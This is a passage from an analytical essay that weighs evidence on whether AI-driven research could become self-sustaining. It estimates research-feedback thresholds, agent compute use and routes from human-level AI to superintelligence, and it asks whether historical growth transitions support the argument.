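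Companies' spending on AI is harder to exaggerate than their staff's claims about it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently expects the agents to be worth a good deal. But the share of computing power may still be small if it started out tiny, and no AI company has published how much of its research budget it spends on running AI.

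### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the same number of index points as before. The estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The condition then holds only if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

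The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly raising engineers' productivity. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, productivity rose only about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

This result depends heavily on how much all software improvements together raise AI's efficiency each year, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold instead of threefold. Changing only this number raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which a fourfold gain would meet. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in METR's survey, comes to about 4% per point and would still fall short. So the feedback is probably too weak at present, but mainly because the fourfold figure is probably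 too high.

Two of the economists, who both work at METR, later called the calibration "very loose" in a METR (2026) note and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may bring larger gains per point than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is not a fringe opinion, although it rests on much the same data.

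Some forecasters expect the threshold to be crossed soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". However, forecasting a date this precise requires confidence about quantities that Cunningham and colleagues could barely estimate.

Progress could also speed up greatly without becoming self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) each day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does today, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading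 companies now employ.

If this multiplied research effort by 1,000 and p was only 0.5, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast. If r was below 1, progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find, but a great deal could happen first. Scarce chips for experiments would reduce the initial speedup, perhaps by a lot.

### Routes to superintelligence, and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large human organisations. Developers could keep scaling up existing methods, discover a new kind of AI, or combine many AI systems into a collective. AI could also improve itself. These routes could operate together. Only self-improvement depends on the feedback loop, so the other routes could still lead to superintelligence if the loop is weak.

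Cheaper computing would help on every route. If the cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues think this could make today's best AI abilities widely available even if they stopped improving. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the mental work AI can supply is growing more than twentyfold each year, and expects a century of technological progress within a decade.

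More mental work doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress. Genewein and colleagues note that if each new ability takes many times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing will bring only linear gains. Better AI might also need so much more computing power that it uses up the savings, and current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. Developers may run short of good training data, though AI can generate some of its own. Obstacles like these usually bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows when they would begin to slow AI research.

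Progress may slow much sooner in some fields than in others, because an AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could accelerate in narrow fields such as software and mathematics while its broader economic effects grew slowly. Such an AI might be very good at improving its own code without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that AI could bring a series of transformative changes instead of one, so looking for a single next stage could be a mistake.

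### Does the argument need the older transitions?

None of the calculations about AI research uses a date from the history of life or an estimate of ancient population, so their results would be the same if the economy had grown at a constant rate since the last ice age. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the long acceleration of human history in support of their growth model, but they find the model's basic picture persuasive even if it describes that history poorly.

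A drawback of this independence is that, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. The farming and industrial transitions are the only known cases in which economy-wide growth rose by a large factor. They show that such a rise can happen, but they took far longer than a few years and worked through human populations, so they can't be used to check an r estimated from AI papers.

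More recent history gives some reason to doubt a software explosion. If AI research resembled agriculture or drug development, r would be well below 1 and software progress would slow down. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI research being unlike research on most technologies that economists have measured.

It also requires a weaker version of the premise that the cause of past acceleration still operates, because AI would have to take over the role that a growing population used to play. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would show whether AI is taking over that role, including how quickly algorithms are improving inside AI companies and how those companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI. The companies could publish all these figures but have so far published only some.
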